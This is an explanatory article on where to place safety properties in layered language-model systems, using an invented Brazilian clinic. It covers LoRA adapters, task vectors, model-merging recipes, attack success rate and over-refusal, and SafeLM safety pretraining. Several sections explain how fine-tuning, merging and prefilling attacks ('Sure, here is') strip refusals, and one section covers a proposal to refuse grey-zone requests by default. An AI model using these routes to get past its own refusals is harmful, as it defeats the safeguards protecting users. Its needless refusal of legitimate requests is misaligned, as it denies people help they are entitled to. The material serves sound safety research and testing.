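# Where to place safety properties in a layered AI system

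## The layers of an AI system and how they are recombined

Many AI products run on a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers commonly build these products in four layers: a core model, adapters that specialise it for a task or setting, a system prompt that gives it standing instructions, and external monitors that check its inputs and outputs.

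A safety property is something a system should reliably do or refuse to do, such as declining to help someone make a weapon. Developers can train the refusal into the core, put it in an adapter, write it into the system prompt, or have a monitor block the answer. But the layers change after that decision. People train the core further, attach a second adapter, blend two models into one, or swap the core for a newer version, and often they are not the people who placed the safety property. Which placements still work after someone has recombined the layers?

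### Four layers in one product

Consider an invented clinic in Brazil that offers its patients a chat assistant for questions about appointments, medicines and symptoms.

The bottom layer is the core model, a large network that has been pretrained and then post-trained. Pretraining teaches the network to predict text, and post-training teaches it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The core is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights, that the network multiplies its inputs by. The clinic uses an open-weight core, meaning the company that trained it published the weights for anyone to download.

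That company controls the core until release and has little control over it afterwards. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a set of tools for testing open-weight models with and without their safeguards, sorts safeguards by how much control over the deployment they require. Rules about who may access a model cannot apply to weights that anyone can download. Refusal training is part of the weights, but anyone with a copy can edit it out.

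An adapter is a small set of added weights that an operator can attach to the core or remove. The clinic has a medical adapter from a hospital software vendor, which makes the core better at clinical questions, and a language adapter from a public repository, which improves its Brazilian Portuguese. The clinic decides whether to attach each adapter, but whoever trained the adapter decided what it does.

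The system prompt is a page of plain text that the clinic's developer wrote and that the core receives before each patient's message. The instructions are to answer in Portuguese, not to diagnose, and to tell anyone with chest pain to call the emergency number. Editing the page doesn't change any weights, and anyone with access to the product's settings can rewrite it in a minute.

An external monitor is a separate program, usually a classifier, that reads the patient's message or the draft answer and can flag or block it. Some monitors instead use small classifiers called activation probes to read the core's internal activations. The clinic rents its monitor from the company that hosts the assistant. With an open-weight core, somebody has to arrange for a monitor. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that some developers will need extra safeguards to match the protections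 around the models that OpenAI serves itself. OpenAI called the document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people would build and maintain the systems that use the models.

The assistant's parts therefore come from the core's developer, the vendor, the adapter's author, the clinic and the host. Only the clinic and the host can test them together.

### How the layers change

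Recombination is any change that puts layers together in a new way. It includes further fine-tuning (training an existing model on new examples), running two adapters at once, merging several models into one, adding or subtracting the effect of a past training run, and replacing the core.

All of this is ordinary practice on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of open models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models there and found that family trees of fine-tuned models vary widely in size and shape. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 21% of downloads go to models derived from another by supervised fine-tuning and 16% to models derived by continued pretraining, while 7% go to models with two or more rounds of derivation. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* also found that model cards, the pages that describe a model, get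 shorter down the family tree and rely more on templates and automatic text. This finding concerns the cards' length, not their safety information specifically, but a clinic that picks up a third-generation model cannot count on a full account of what the earlier developers did.

Replacing the core can be the most abrupt change. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* describes a toolkit that let app developers train adapters of about 160 MB for Apple's on-device language model. Each adapter works with only one version of the model, so developers had to train a new one whenever Apple updated the core, and Apple told them to evaluate every adapter for safety as well as quality. The last release of the toolkit does not work with version 27 of Apple's operating systems. When a developer asked for an update in the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, the reply was that Apple no longer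 supports adapters as of that version, so developers who had put a safety property in an adapter lost that layer.

### LoRA and adapter stacking

The most common kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *LoRA* as a substitute for full fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. Full fine-tuning changes every weight and produces a complete new copy of the model for each task.

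Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices. A matrix W turns an input vector x into an output Wx. LoRA freezes W and adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so the product BA has the same shape as W. Whoever trains the adapter chooses the rank r, and sets it far below d and k. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the adapted model is identical to the core at first. Most implementations also multiply BA by a constant, which does not affect the argument here.

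A low-rank adapter is much smaller than the matrix it modifies. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as an example matrix width and uses a rank of 8. A square matrix of that width holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. Its adapter holds 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. Hu and colleagues tried the method on GPT-3, where the matrices are up to 12,288 wide, and found that a rank of one or two could be enough. At rank 4, with adapters on only two kinds of matrix, the file for one task shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred specialised versions sharing one base model would take about 354 GB, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full copies.

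A small adapter can make a large difference to a model's behaviour. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction datasets, and fell behind only when the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its answers, even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning. A rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-weight Llama model has about 3 million weights, while Thinking Machines estimated that a training run on 10,000 mathematics problems supplies only about 320,000 bits of information. An adapter that size has ample capacity to add or remove a habit of refusing requests.

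An operator can use a LoRA adapter in two ways. They can keep A and B as separate files and compute their contribution as the model runs, which lets a single server hold many adapters in memory and serve different customers from one core. Or they can compute W + BA once, store the result and discard the separate files, which makes the model slightly faster. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting BA restores the old W, but that requires someone to have kept A and B. The choice matters a good deal for later inspection, because an inspector can detach a separate adapter and test the core without it, but can't tell from the merged matrix alone which part came from the core and which from the adapter.

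Adapter stacking means running a core with two or more adapters active at once. In the clinic's case the sum gets one more term:

W' = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

where B₁A₁ is the medical adapter and B₂A₂ the language adapter. Each adapter contributes to the output for every input. The language adapter does not go quiet when the question is medical, and nobody trained either adapter with the other one present.

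How much stacked adapters interfere with each other depends on the case. In *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained separate rank-8 adapters for a range of tasks and combined them using fifteen methods, including a new one of their own. With a small Llama model and six language-understanding tasks, plain averaging of the adapters had a mean score of only 0.016, against 0.823 for the new method. The gap was much smaller on a suite of three domain tasks (0.695 against 0.887), and there was almost none with a Qwen model and six harder reasoning tasks (0.772 against 0.770). The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because it includes a training pass over data from all the tasks and averaging does not. Even so, the results of averaging varied so much between suites that it would be hard to predict how well it will work for the clinic.

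### Task vectors

Stacking adds up changes to a core. The same idea works for fully fine-tuned models once one has a name for the change. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call it a task vector: the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning on a task. With θ for the complete list of weights,

τ = θ_after − θ_before

One can add a task vector to any model of the same architecture, usually with a scaling factor λ: θ_new = θ + λτ. Adding it to the original model with λ = 1 gives back the fine-tuned model. A LoRA adapter is a task vector in compact form, because BA is the difference between W' and W.

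Task vectors can also be subtracted, and the best-known demonstration concerns safety. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on highly toxic internet comments, which raised the toxic share of its output from 4.8% to 57%. They then computed the task vector of that training and subtracted it from the original model. This reduced the toxic share to 0.8% and hardly changed the model's skill at predicting ordinary text. The exact figures will not carry over to today's much larger models, but one vector can still push the behaviour either way, depending on whether it is added or subtracted.

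Adding several vectors lets one model do several tasks, with some loss of accuracy. In tests with eight image-recognition tasks, a model with two added vectors kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the two specialised models. With all eight vectors, the best result was 91.2%.

### Five ways to merge models

Model merging combines the weights of several fine-tuned models into one without further training. It needs no training data and little computing power. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) describes MergeKit, a free tool that runs on a laptop. People have used it to merge thousands of models. Companies, including Cohere, also merge models.

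The models must normally share an architecture and a common ancestor. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give a bound that shows why. Write 𝓛 for the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Then for two trained models θ₁ and θ₂,

𝓛(average of θ₁ and θ₂) ≤ average of 𝓛(θ₁) and 𝓛(θ₂) + (L/8)·‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where L measures how sharply the loss can curve. Models that began from the same weights stay close together, so the last term stays small. The guarantee covers only what the loss measures, though. If the loss reflects medical accuracy, the bound is silent about refusals.

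Five recipes come up again and again in the literature.

Linear averaging takes the mean of each weight across the models. This is the same as adding the mean of the task vectors to the common ancestor, so a change found in only one of N models shrinks to 1/N of its size. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) say in *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* that simple averaging generally gives unsatisfactory results.

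Task arithmetic adds the task vectors, scaled by λ, to the ancestor: θ = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + …). It does not divide the changes by the number of models, but changes in opposite directions cancel. Whoever merges the models also has to choose λ, preferably by testing several values.

SLERP, or spherical linear interpolation, blends two models' weights along an arc instead of a straight line. If Ω is the angle between the two lists of weights, θ₁ and θ₂, and α is the second model's share, the result is [sin((1−α)Ω)/sin Ω]·θ₁ + [sin(αΩ)/sin Ω]·θ₂. Following the arc avoids the loss of overall magnitude that a straight average causes. The *Amadeus-Verbo Technical Report* (2025) describes a real case similar to the clinic's language layer, in which SLERP was used to merge Portuguese-trained Qwen2.5 models with Qwen's own instruction-following versions.

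*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) introduced TIES, which stands for trim, elect sign and merge. The method first keeps only the largest changes in each task vector, typically the top 20%, and sets the others to zero. Then, for each weight, it adds up the remaining changes, takes the sign of the total, and averages only the changes that have this sign.

DARE (drop and rescale) prepares task vectors for one of the other recipes. In *Language Models are Super Mario*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) set a random share p of the weight changes to zero and multiply the rest by 1/(1−p), which keeps the expected change the same. They could drop 90% and sometimes 99% of the changes with little effect on skills, as long as the changes were small. The method failed after continued pretraining, which changes the weights much more.

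### A two-weight example

In a simplified example, a model has only two weights, both equal to 1.0. Safety training raises the second weight by 0.4, so the safety vector is (0, +0.4) and the safe model is (1.0, 1.4). Somebody else trains the same base model on a medical skill, which gives a skill vector of (+0.6, −0.2) and a skilled model of (1.6, 0.8). The medical training had nothing to do with safety. It lowered the second weight a little because that happened to help with medical questions.

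Merging the two models gives the following results.

| Recipe | Merged weights | What remains of the safety shift of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear averaging | (1.3, 1.1) | 0.1 |
| SLERP, halfway | (1.34, 1.13) | 0.13 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | (1.6, 1.2) | 0.2 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 0.4 | (1.24, 1.08) | 0.08 |
| TIES, λ = 1 | (1.6, 1.4) | 0.4 |
| DARE with p = 0.5, then task arithmetic, λ = 1 | varies from draw to draw | 0.2 on average, from −0.4 to +0.8 |

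Averaging halves the safety shift from 0.4 to 0.2, and half of the skill's −0.2 then reduces it to 0.1. Adding both vectors avoids the halving but subtracts the full 0.2, leaving 0.2. The setting of λ matters as much as the choice of recipe. Yadav and colleagues cite a λ of 0.4 as the recommended value when there is no data for tuning it, and at that value addition keeps less of the safety shift than averaging does.

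When two changes have opposite signs, TIES keeps the one larger in magnitude, whether or not it is related to safety. In this example, the changes to the second weight are +0.4 and −0.2, so the total is positive and TIES keeps the safety change and discards the −0.2. If the medical training had instead lowered that weight by 0.6, the total would be negative and TIES would discard the safety change. The second weight would end up at 0.4, well below where it started, whereas plain addition would leave it at 0.8. Such conflicts are not rare. Yadav and colleagues found opposing signs even between two models, and more of them with every model they added.

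DARE's wide spread is partly an artefact of the tiny example. With billions of weights the random gains and losses largely even out.

Refusal in a real model depends on many weights together, so halving a weight change does not necessarily halve the number of refusals. The model might keep refusing almost everything it refused before, or it might stop refusing altogether. The arithmetic explains how a property can weaken without anyone intending it, but testing the model is the only way to find out whether that happened.

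Researchers often publish merges without that test. Goddard and colleagues merged Meditron-7B, a model with extra pretraining on medical texts, with the chat version of Llama 2, which is roughly what the clinic would do if it wanted a medical model that also converses well. The SLERP merge scored 39.2 on questions from the US medical licensing exam, ahead of both Meditron (38.4) and the chat model (35.9), and it also beat both on a broad test of general knowledge. The merge that combined DARE and TIES did worse than Meditron on the licensing questions, which is consistent with the finding that DARE suits small changes and fails after continued pretraining. The clinic would choose SLERP based on these scores. But the chat model was the parent with the refusal training, and the comparison would not have detected a loss of refusals because all six benchmarks measure knowledge or reasoning.

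### Attack success rate and over-refusal

Experiments on this subject often measure attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with, so a lower rate is safer. Suppose the clinic sends 200 harmful requests to its core and the core complies with 6 of them, for an ASR of 3%. The clinic then attaches its two adapters, sends the same 200 requests, and gets 40 harmful answers, for an ASR of 20%. The adapters have made the refusal training less effective, although nobody intended them to. The word "attack" comes from security testing, where people disguise their requests to get past a safeguard, but researchers also use the term when the harmful requests are undisguised.

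Over-refusal is the opposite failure, in which a system refuses harmless requests. This is serious in a clinic, where a parent may need to know how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler, or a patient may need to know whether a prescription is safe with alcohol, even though a poisoner might ask similar questions. Testers measure over-refusal as the share of harmless requests that a system refuses, ideally using requests that sound alarming but are harmless. An ASR means little without the over-refusal rate, because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero.

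Both figures also depend on which layers were present during the test. The clinic's core, the core with two adapters, and the full assistant with its system prompt and monitor can each have a different ASR on the same 200 requests.

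## Stating the safety property and testing whether it survives

Testers need to state which safety property they mean before they can test whether it survived a change. A model may be safe because it lacks dangerous knowledge, or because it has that knowledge but refuses to share it. These two properties can fail separately, and they belong in different layers.

### Five kinds of safety property

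Evaluators commonly separate capabilities from propensities. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) defines capabilities as what models can do and propensities as how they tend to behave. Deciding where to put a safety property requires dividing properties more finely, into five kinds.

A model can lack dangerous knowledge. If someone asks the clinic's assistant how to make a virus more contagious, a core that never learned the relevant biology can't help, however they phrase the request. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, or try to delete the knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, warns that many unlearning methods hide the knowledge instead of deleting it.

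A model can refuse harmful requests that it has the knowledge to answer. The clinic's core knows which drugs are lethal in combination, because that is ordinary pharmacology, but it declines when a user asks how to poison a relative without leaving a trace. The core can stop refusing without losing that knowledge. In the clinic's earlier test, attaching two adapters raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 3% to 20% without teaching the core anything about poisons.

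The clinic might have the core label how harmful each incoming message is, from 0 (harmless) to 3 (severe), so that staff read the worst ones first. A model that refuses well does not necessarily grade well. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small Gemma model, one to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale and one to refuse jailbreaks, which are harmful requests in disguise. The grader labelled 77.0% of the medical prompts correctly but refused only 0.8% of the jailbreaks. The refuser turned down 88.0% of the jailbreaks but graded only 0.8% of the medical prompts correctly. Guessing would have scored about 25%, so the refuser was presumably declining to give a grade. When Choudhary and colleagues merged the two copies, the resulting model kept most of the refusals but lost the ability to grade.

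Experiments on models' internal activations also separate grading from refusing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* identifies one direction in the activations that tracks whether a request is harmful and another that triggers a refusal. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests hardly changed its internal representation of harm. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that refusing and moral judgment are separate decisions inside several open models, though how much they overlap varies between model families.

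A model can follow an operator's rule, such as a clinic's instruction that its assistant not diagnose patients. Diagnosis isn't harmful in itself, and a hospital using the same core model might want it, so the developer can't sensibly train the rule into every copy. The developer can only train the general skill of following such rules. That skill has limits. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long stretches of work until it trained them specifically to retain those instructions.

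Finally, a system can restrict a capability to certain users. The clinic may want to give its pharmacists the exact lethal dose of a sedative but give its patients only a warning, even when both ask in the same words. Wybitul calls such requests the grey zone, where harm depends on who is asking and why. A patient can type "I am a pharmacist", so the system needs evidence from outside the conversation. Wybitul proposes refusing grey-zone requests by default, sorting answers into categories by risk, and checking whether the user has the right credential for each category. An identity check would cost under two dollars per user, and the riskiest categories would require a professional certificate. Nobody had tested this design when Wybitul published it.

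### Can safety belong to a model at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that people who try to build safety into models are mostly working in the wrong place. They reason that whether an output causes harm depends on what someone does with it, and that the model usually cannot find this out because an adversary can leave the context out of the request.

Their main example is phishing. A phishing email asks the recipient to click a link, as many legitimate emails do. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the attacker never has to show the model. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse to write emails. They make a similar point about biological weapons, where most of the questions a terrorist would ask are general questions about synthetic biology. A propagandist can likewise ask for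 accurate news summaries and add the misleading context afterwards.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should sit mainly outside the model. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. They argue that developers who rely on the model alone will both miss misuse and refuse innocent requests.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is narrower than their title suggests. It mainly concerns misuse, and they say it applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They also exempt content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A correction to the essay covers nonconsensual sexual images. A model can't tell whether someone consented, but they accept that refusing all nudity can be a worthwhile tradeoff, unlike refusing all emails.

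Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied in May 2024 with a post called *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. O'Keefe agreed with many of their points but objected to the blanket claim. The post argues that safety is a model property in the sense that changing the model is sometimes a good way to reduce harm. In other cases, it argues, changing the system or how people deploy it is better, and choosing between these options takes judgment about the particular case.

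The two sides are partly answering different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether anyone can tell that an output is safe by looking at the model alone. O'Keefe asks whether it is ever worth intervening on the model. Someone can answer no to the first and yes to the second, as the correction about nudity shows. The practical question is how many legitimate users lose out when the model acts without context. The clinic's patients don't need virus-engineering protocols, so they lose nothing if the core lacks that knowledge. But they constantly need to ask about doses, and a core that refused all such questions would be useless to them. Even for a general-purpose assistant, Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries.

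Part of the original argument is weaker now than it was in 2024, when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that information on creating pathogens was already on the internet and that the hard part was the laboratory work. Wybitul cites a later study in which frontier models had more tacit knowledge of virology than 94% of expert virologists. Laboratory work depends on this practical knowledge, so there is now more reason to keep it out of a model or to restrict who can use the model. It is still true that most of the individual questions look innocent.

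More recent evidence for the importance of context comes from medicine. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, gave 34 models 200 radiology questions under six conditions, which differed mainly in the reference material the models received. They counted high-risk errors, which are wrong answers that could plausibly lead to serious harm if someone acted on them. The condition accounted for 45% of the variation in these errors and the model family for 8%. The average rate was 12.0% with no reference material and 2.6% with a short explanation from a clinician. However, the clinicians knew the correct answers when they wrote the explanations, and with articles from an ordinary search the rate was still 9.6%. A real clinic should therefore expect a much smaller gain than the clinicians' explanations produced.

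O'Keefe's argument fits missing knowledge best, because a core that lacks the knowledge lacks it in every context. It also fits refusals of requests that would be harmful from anyone, and most of grading, which a tester can check by giving the model labelled messages. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument fits user restrictions best, because nothing in the text of a question proves who typed it. It also fits refusals in the grey zone. Both arguments apply to operator rules, because the clinic supplies the rule from outside and the core has to be good at following rules.

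Later work tends to combine the two positions. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), participants agreed that the harm from an unsafe action depends on context. A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of someone who needs assistance. A report on mitigations by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, covers both model-level and system-level measures. *AI Safety* (2026) assigns each failure to the level where it mainly arises, without treating that level as the only cause. A safety property can likewise belong mainly to one layer and still need support from another.

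### What counts as survival

A safety property survives a recombination if the system does about as well after the change as it did before, on the same tests. Three differences are needed to check this:

ΔASR = ASR after − ASR before

Δover-refusal = over-refusal after − over-refusal before

Δcapability = capability after − capability before

Capability here means the score on the system's ordinary work, such as medical exam questions. The clinic should set a tolerance for each difference before it runs the tests. It might accept a rise of up to 5 points in ASR and in over-refusal, and a fall of up to 3 points in capability. These numbers are a policy choice, and a system that handles more dangerous requests would need tighter limits.

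Both runs should use the same prompts, generation settings and grading method. The other layers should also stay the same, because a monitor present only in the second run could hide a loss of refusals in the core.

The usual ASR suits refusals. To test whether a model lacks certain knowledge, the harmful requests should be questions it could answer only with that knowledge. For an operator's rule, the tester can count how often the assistant breaks the rule, including late in long conversations. For a user restriction, the tester can count how often unverified users get restricted answers, and treat refusing a verified user as over-refusal. Grading needs its own accuracy score, because a model can lose the ability to grade while its ASR stays low.

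To see why the clinic needs all three differences, suppose it tries three ways of merging its core with a medical model.

| System | ASR | Over-refusal | Exam questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core before merging | 3% | 5% | 62% |
| Merge A | 20% | 4% | 68% |
| Merge B | 1% | 70% | 61% |
| Merge C | 0% | 0% | 2% |

Merge A has lost much of its refusal training, and only the ASR shows this. Merge B still answers exam questions but refuses almost any patient who mentions a drug. Merge C produces gibberish, which contains no harmful help and nothing a grader would recognise as a refusal. It therefore gets the best possible score on both safety measures, and only the exam shows that it is broken.

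Real merges fail like this too. In *LED-Merging*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) used an existing method, Model Stock, to combine a general assistant, WizardLM-13B, with a version of Llama 2 trained to write code. The merged model could no longer follow common instructions. In their results table, it solved 14.0% of a set of Python problems (their text says 6.2%), while the two original models solved 31.4% and 22.8%. When they asked it how to make a toxic mercury compound, it printed a stock system prompt about being helpful and harmless and then replied that it did not understand, which an ASR test would count as a safe answer.

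Ma and colleagues did not report an ASR for this merge because a model that rejects everything or produces template text is only superficially safe. They add that older merging methods sometimes cause this failure, which results in a very low ASR. Anyone comparing merges by ASR alone could therefore pick a broken model as the safest.

Capability scores can also mislead. Ma and colleagues describe merged models that reached the right answer to a mathematics problem and then kept repeating it. A grader that checks only the final number would mark these answers correct. A few dozen raw answers are worth reading after every merge, whatever the scores.

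Over-refusal can rise even when nothing is broken. When Choudhary and colleagues trained their Gemma model to refuse jailbreaks, its refusal rate rose from 28.7% to 88.0% on jailbreaks and from 7.1% to 26.2% on harmless prompts. Making an external monitor more sensitive involves a similar tradeoff.

### How many prompts a test needs

A test uses a sample of all the harmful requests that people might send, so its result would be somewhat different with another sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommended that researchers report this uncertainty, which was then uncommon for question-and-answer tests of language models. If a share p of N independent prompts gets a harmful answer, the usual formulas are:

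standard error = √(p(1 − p)/N)

95% margin = 1.96 × standard error

If the measured attack success rate is 20% on 400 prompts, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/400) = 0.02, so the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way. With 50 prompts, the standard error is 0.057 and the margin is about 11 points, so the true rate could be from 9% to 31%. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts.

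Testing whether the property survives means comparing two results, both of which have sampling error. Suppose the clinic's ASR on 400 prompts rises from 20% to 26% after it attaches a new adapter. If it had used a different set of 400 prompts each time, the 6-point rise would barely exceed the margin of error of 5.8 points.

Using the same prompts in both runs helps a lot because the clinic can compare the answers one by one. Suppose 30 prompts went from a refusal to a harmful answer and 6 went the other way, for a net change of 24 out of 400. The other 364 prompts had the same result in both runs and add very little to the error. The margin on the 6-point rise falls to 2.9 points, so the true rise is probably between 3 and 9 points. The adapter has clearly made the core less safe, but the clinic needs more prompts to find out whether the rise exceeds its tolerance of 5 points. With only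 50 prompts and the same proportion of changed answers, the margin would be about 8 points, and the clinic couldn't tell whether the ASR had risen at all.

Finding "no significant change" in a small test is therefore not evidence that refusal survived. The clinic should conclude that refusal survived only if the whole range of plausible changes lies within its tolerance.

The simple formula also understates the margin of error in small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated thousands of evaluations with known true rates. With 100 questions, ranges that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely when a model gives no harmful answers, because it puts the margin at zero. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which standard statistics software can calculate.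 For a model that gives no harmful answers to 50 prompts, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 7%.

All these calculations assume the prompts are independent. If the clinic gets its 400 prompts by writing ten versions of each of 40 harmful questions, a model that answers one version of a question will probably answer most of the others. The real margin is then wider than 4 points, and 400 different questions would make a better test.

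## Training safety into the core model

A developer can train safety into a core model during pretraining or add it in post-training. Most developers rely mainly on post-training, which takes far less data and is easier to redo. With either method, the core may refuse nearly every harmful request at release, but the results differ when somebody trains the core further.

### How harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

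Refusals learned in post-training can wear off when someone fine-tunes the model on harmless data. Xiangyu Qi and other researchers had shown this by 2024, and also found that ten deliberately harmful examples could be enough to break a model's refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes the usual pattern. A post-trained chat model starts with an attack success rate near zero. The rate rises sharply when someone fine-tunes the model on examples that contain no harmful content and no refusals. It sometimes levels off after as few as 100 examples, and the clinic could collect that many booking conversations in a day.

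The best-known explanation is that post-trained refusal is shallow, meaning it depends on the first few words of the answer. Post-training makes the model much more likely to begin with "I'm sorry, but I can't", but changes the later words much less. After that opening, the model almost always goes on to refuse, because pretraining taught it to continue text consistently. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the shallowness to this consistency.

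A model tends to stay consistent with how its answer begins, so it is less likely to refuse if the answer doesn't open with a refusal. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes "Sure, here is" at the start of the model's answer and lets the model continue. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang et al., 2026) describes such attacks as generally more effective than rewording the request. Harmless fine-tuning could also change the opening words by accident. For example, every answer in a set of solved maths problems begins with the solution, so training on them teaches the model to start without the apology that opens a refusal.

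Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give a mathematical reason why the opening matters so much. Let p be the probability that an answer will turn out safe, given the words so far. Their formula says that a small change in the model's choice of the next word affects overall safety in proportion to three things multiplied together:

(how often the model reaches this point) × p(1 − p) × (how far the change favours words typical of safe answers)

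Suppose p is 0.9 before the first word, so p(1 − p) is 0.09. After the words "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", p might be 0.999, which makes p(1 − p) about 0.001. The same change in word choice therefore counts about 90 times as much at the start of the answer. The model also produces any particular short opening more often than any particular long one.

The theory also explains why later training tends to reverse earlier training. Huang and colleagues split the effect of fine-tuning into a driving force, which comes from the new data, and a rebound force, which comes from the model's existing habits. In the simplest case,

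rebound = −p × C(safe) + (1 − p) × C(unsafe)

where C is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next words. C equals 1 if the model always picks the same word, and it is close to 0 if the model picks among many. Take a model with p = 0.95 whose unsafe answers have C = 0.1. If its refusals always open with the same word, the rebound is −0.945. If they open with ten different words equally often, it is −0.09. A model that learned a narrow set of stock refusals should therefore lose them more easily, and Huang and colleagues saw results consistent with this when they varied the diversity of the training data. The derivation assumes that the way examples influence one another stays fairly stable during fine-tuning, which earlier work had checked only for short runs.

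Refusals lost to fine-tuning are often easy to restore. Huang and colleagues found that a model relearns safe behaviour faster than it first learned it, even when fine-tuning has removed most visible signs of the original training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* offers a compatible explanation, that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that routes a harmful request to a refusal. This fits the earlier finding that a model fine-tuned to accept harmful requests still represents them internally as harmful.

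The person doing the fine-tuning can also prevent much of the loss. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) introduces a method that keeps the model's confidence in a small set of safety-related words close to that of the original model, while leaving its confidence in other words largely free to change. The model learned its new task without its refusals degrading. This result is further evidence for the shallow account, but the method protects the clinic only if everyone who fine-tunes the core uses it. Adding a safety prompt after fine-tuning has the same limitation.

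### The SafeLM recipe

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model's safety last by changing its pretraining text. Their model, SafeLM, has 1.7 billion weights.

The researchers first scored web text for safety, from 0 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). GPT-4o-mini scored a sample, which they used to train a small classifier. The classifier and a larger language model then each scored the pretraining text, and each document got the higher of its two scores. Using the higher score catches more harmful text but also flags some harmless text.

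Documents with a score of 0 went into the training data unchanged. A Llama model rewrote those with scores of 1 to 3, keeping the facts and explaining the harm. One original was a web listing for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, which noted that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynching was and its connection to racism. The rewriting used twelve prompts, for formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures, and produced about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

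Maini and colleagues turned text that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one person asks for something harmful and the other politely declines, explains why, and suggests an alternative if there is one. They then rewrote these dialogues as educational articles, so that the model would be trained on the same moral lessons outside conversations.

The training data also had a warning tag scattered through its unsafe text, and the model learned to predict the tag wherever content was harmful. When the model writes an answer, a procedure called SafeBeam compares several possible continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag.

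To find out which steps mattered, Maini and colleagues pretrained several versions of a model and gave them all nearly the same post-training, including refusal examples. After this, every version had an attack success rate near zero, so a test before release would have shown little difference between them. They then fine-tuned each version on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and tested again.

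| Pretraining data | ASR after maths fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| With warning tags added | about 8% |

Removing the harmful text without replacing it made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen harmful content does not learn how to respond to it. The tags worked only when they were added during pretraining. When the team added them in post-training, the ASR after maths fine-tuning was about 30%. The tags also depend on SafeBeam, so the clinic would have to make sure that whoever hosts its assistant runs that procedure.

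In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-weight models on harmless text alone for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of pretraining, then used the SafeLM data for the rest. Models trained only on harmless text were again the least safe straight after pretraining. With ordinary text generation, starting the SafeLM data at 20% or 60% was best at that stage, while starting at 0% or 20% was best after maths fine-tuning. With SafeBeam, starting at 0% was best. A developer who expects others to fine-tune the model and use ordinary text generation could reasonably start at about 20%.

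### SafeLM and SmolLM2 after maths fine-tuning

In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, a second team (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared SafeLM with SmolLM2-1.7B, an ordinary model with the same architecture. They gave both models the same safety post-training, then measured the average attack success rate on four sets of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning the models on maths. The rate rose from 0.16% to 0.80% for SafeLM and from 2.58% to 14.16% for SmolLM2.

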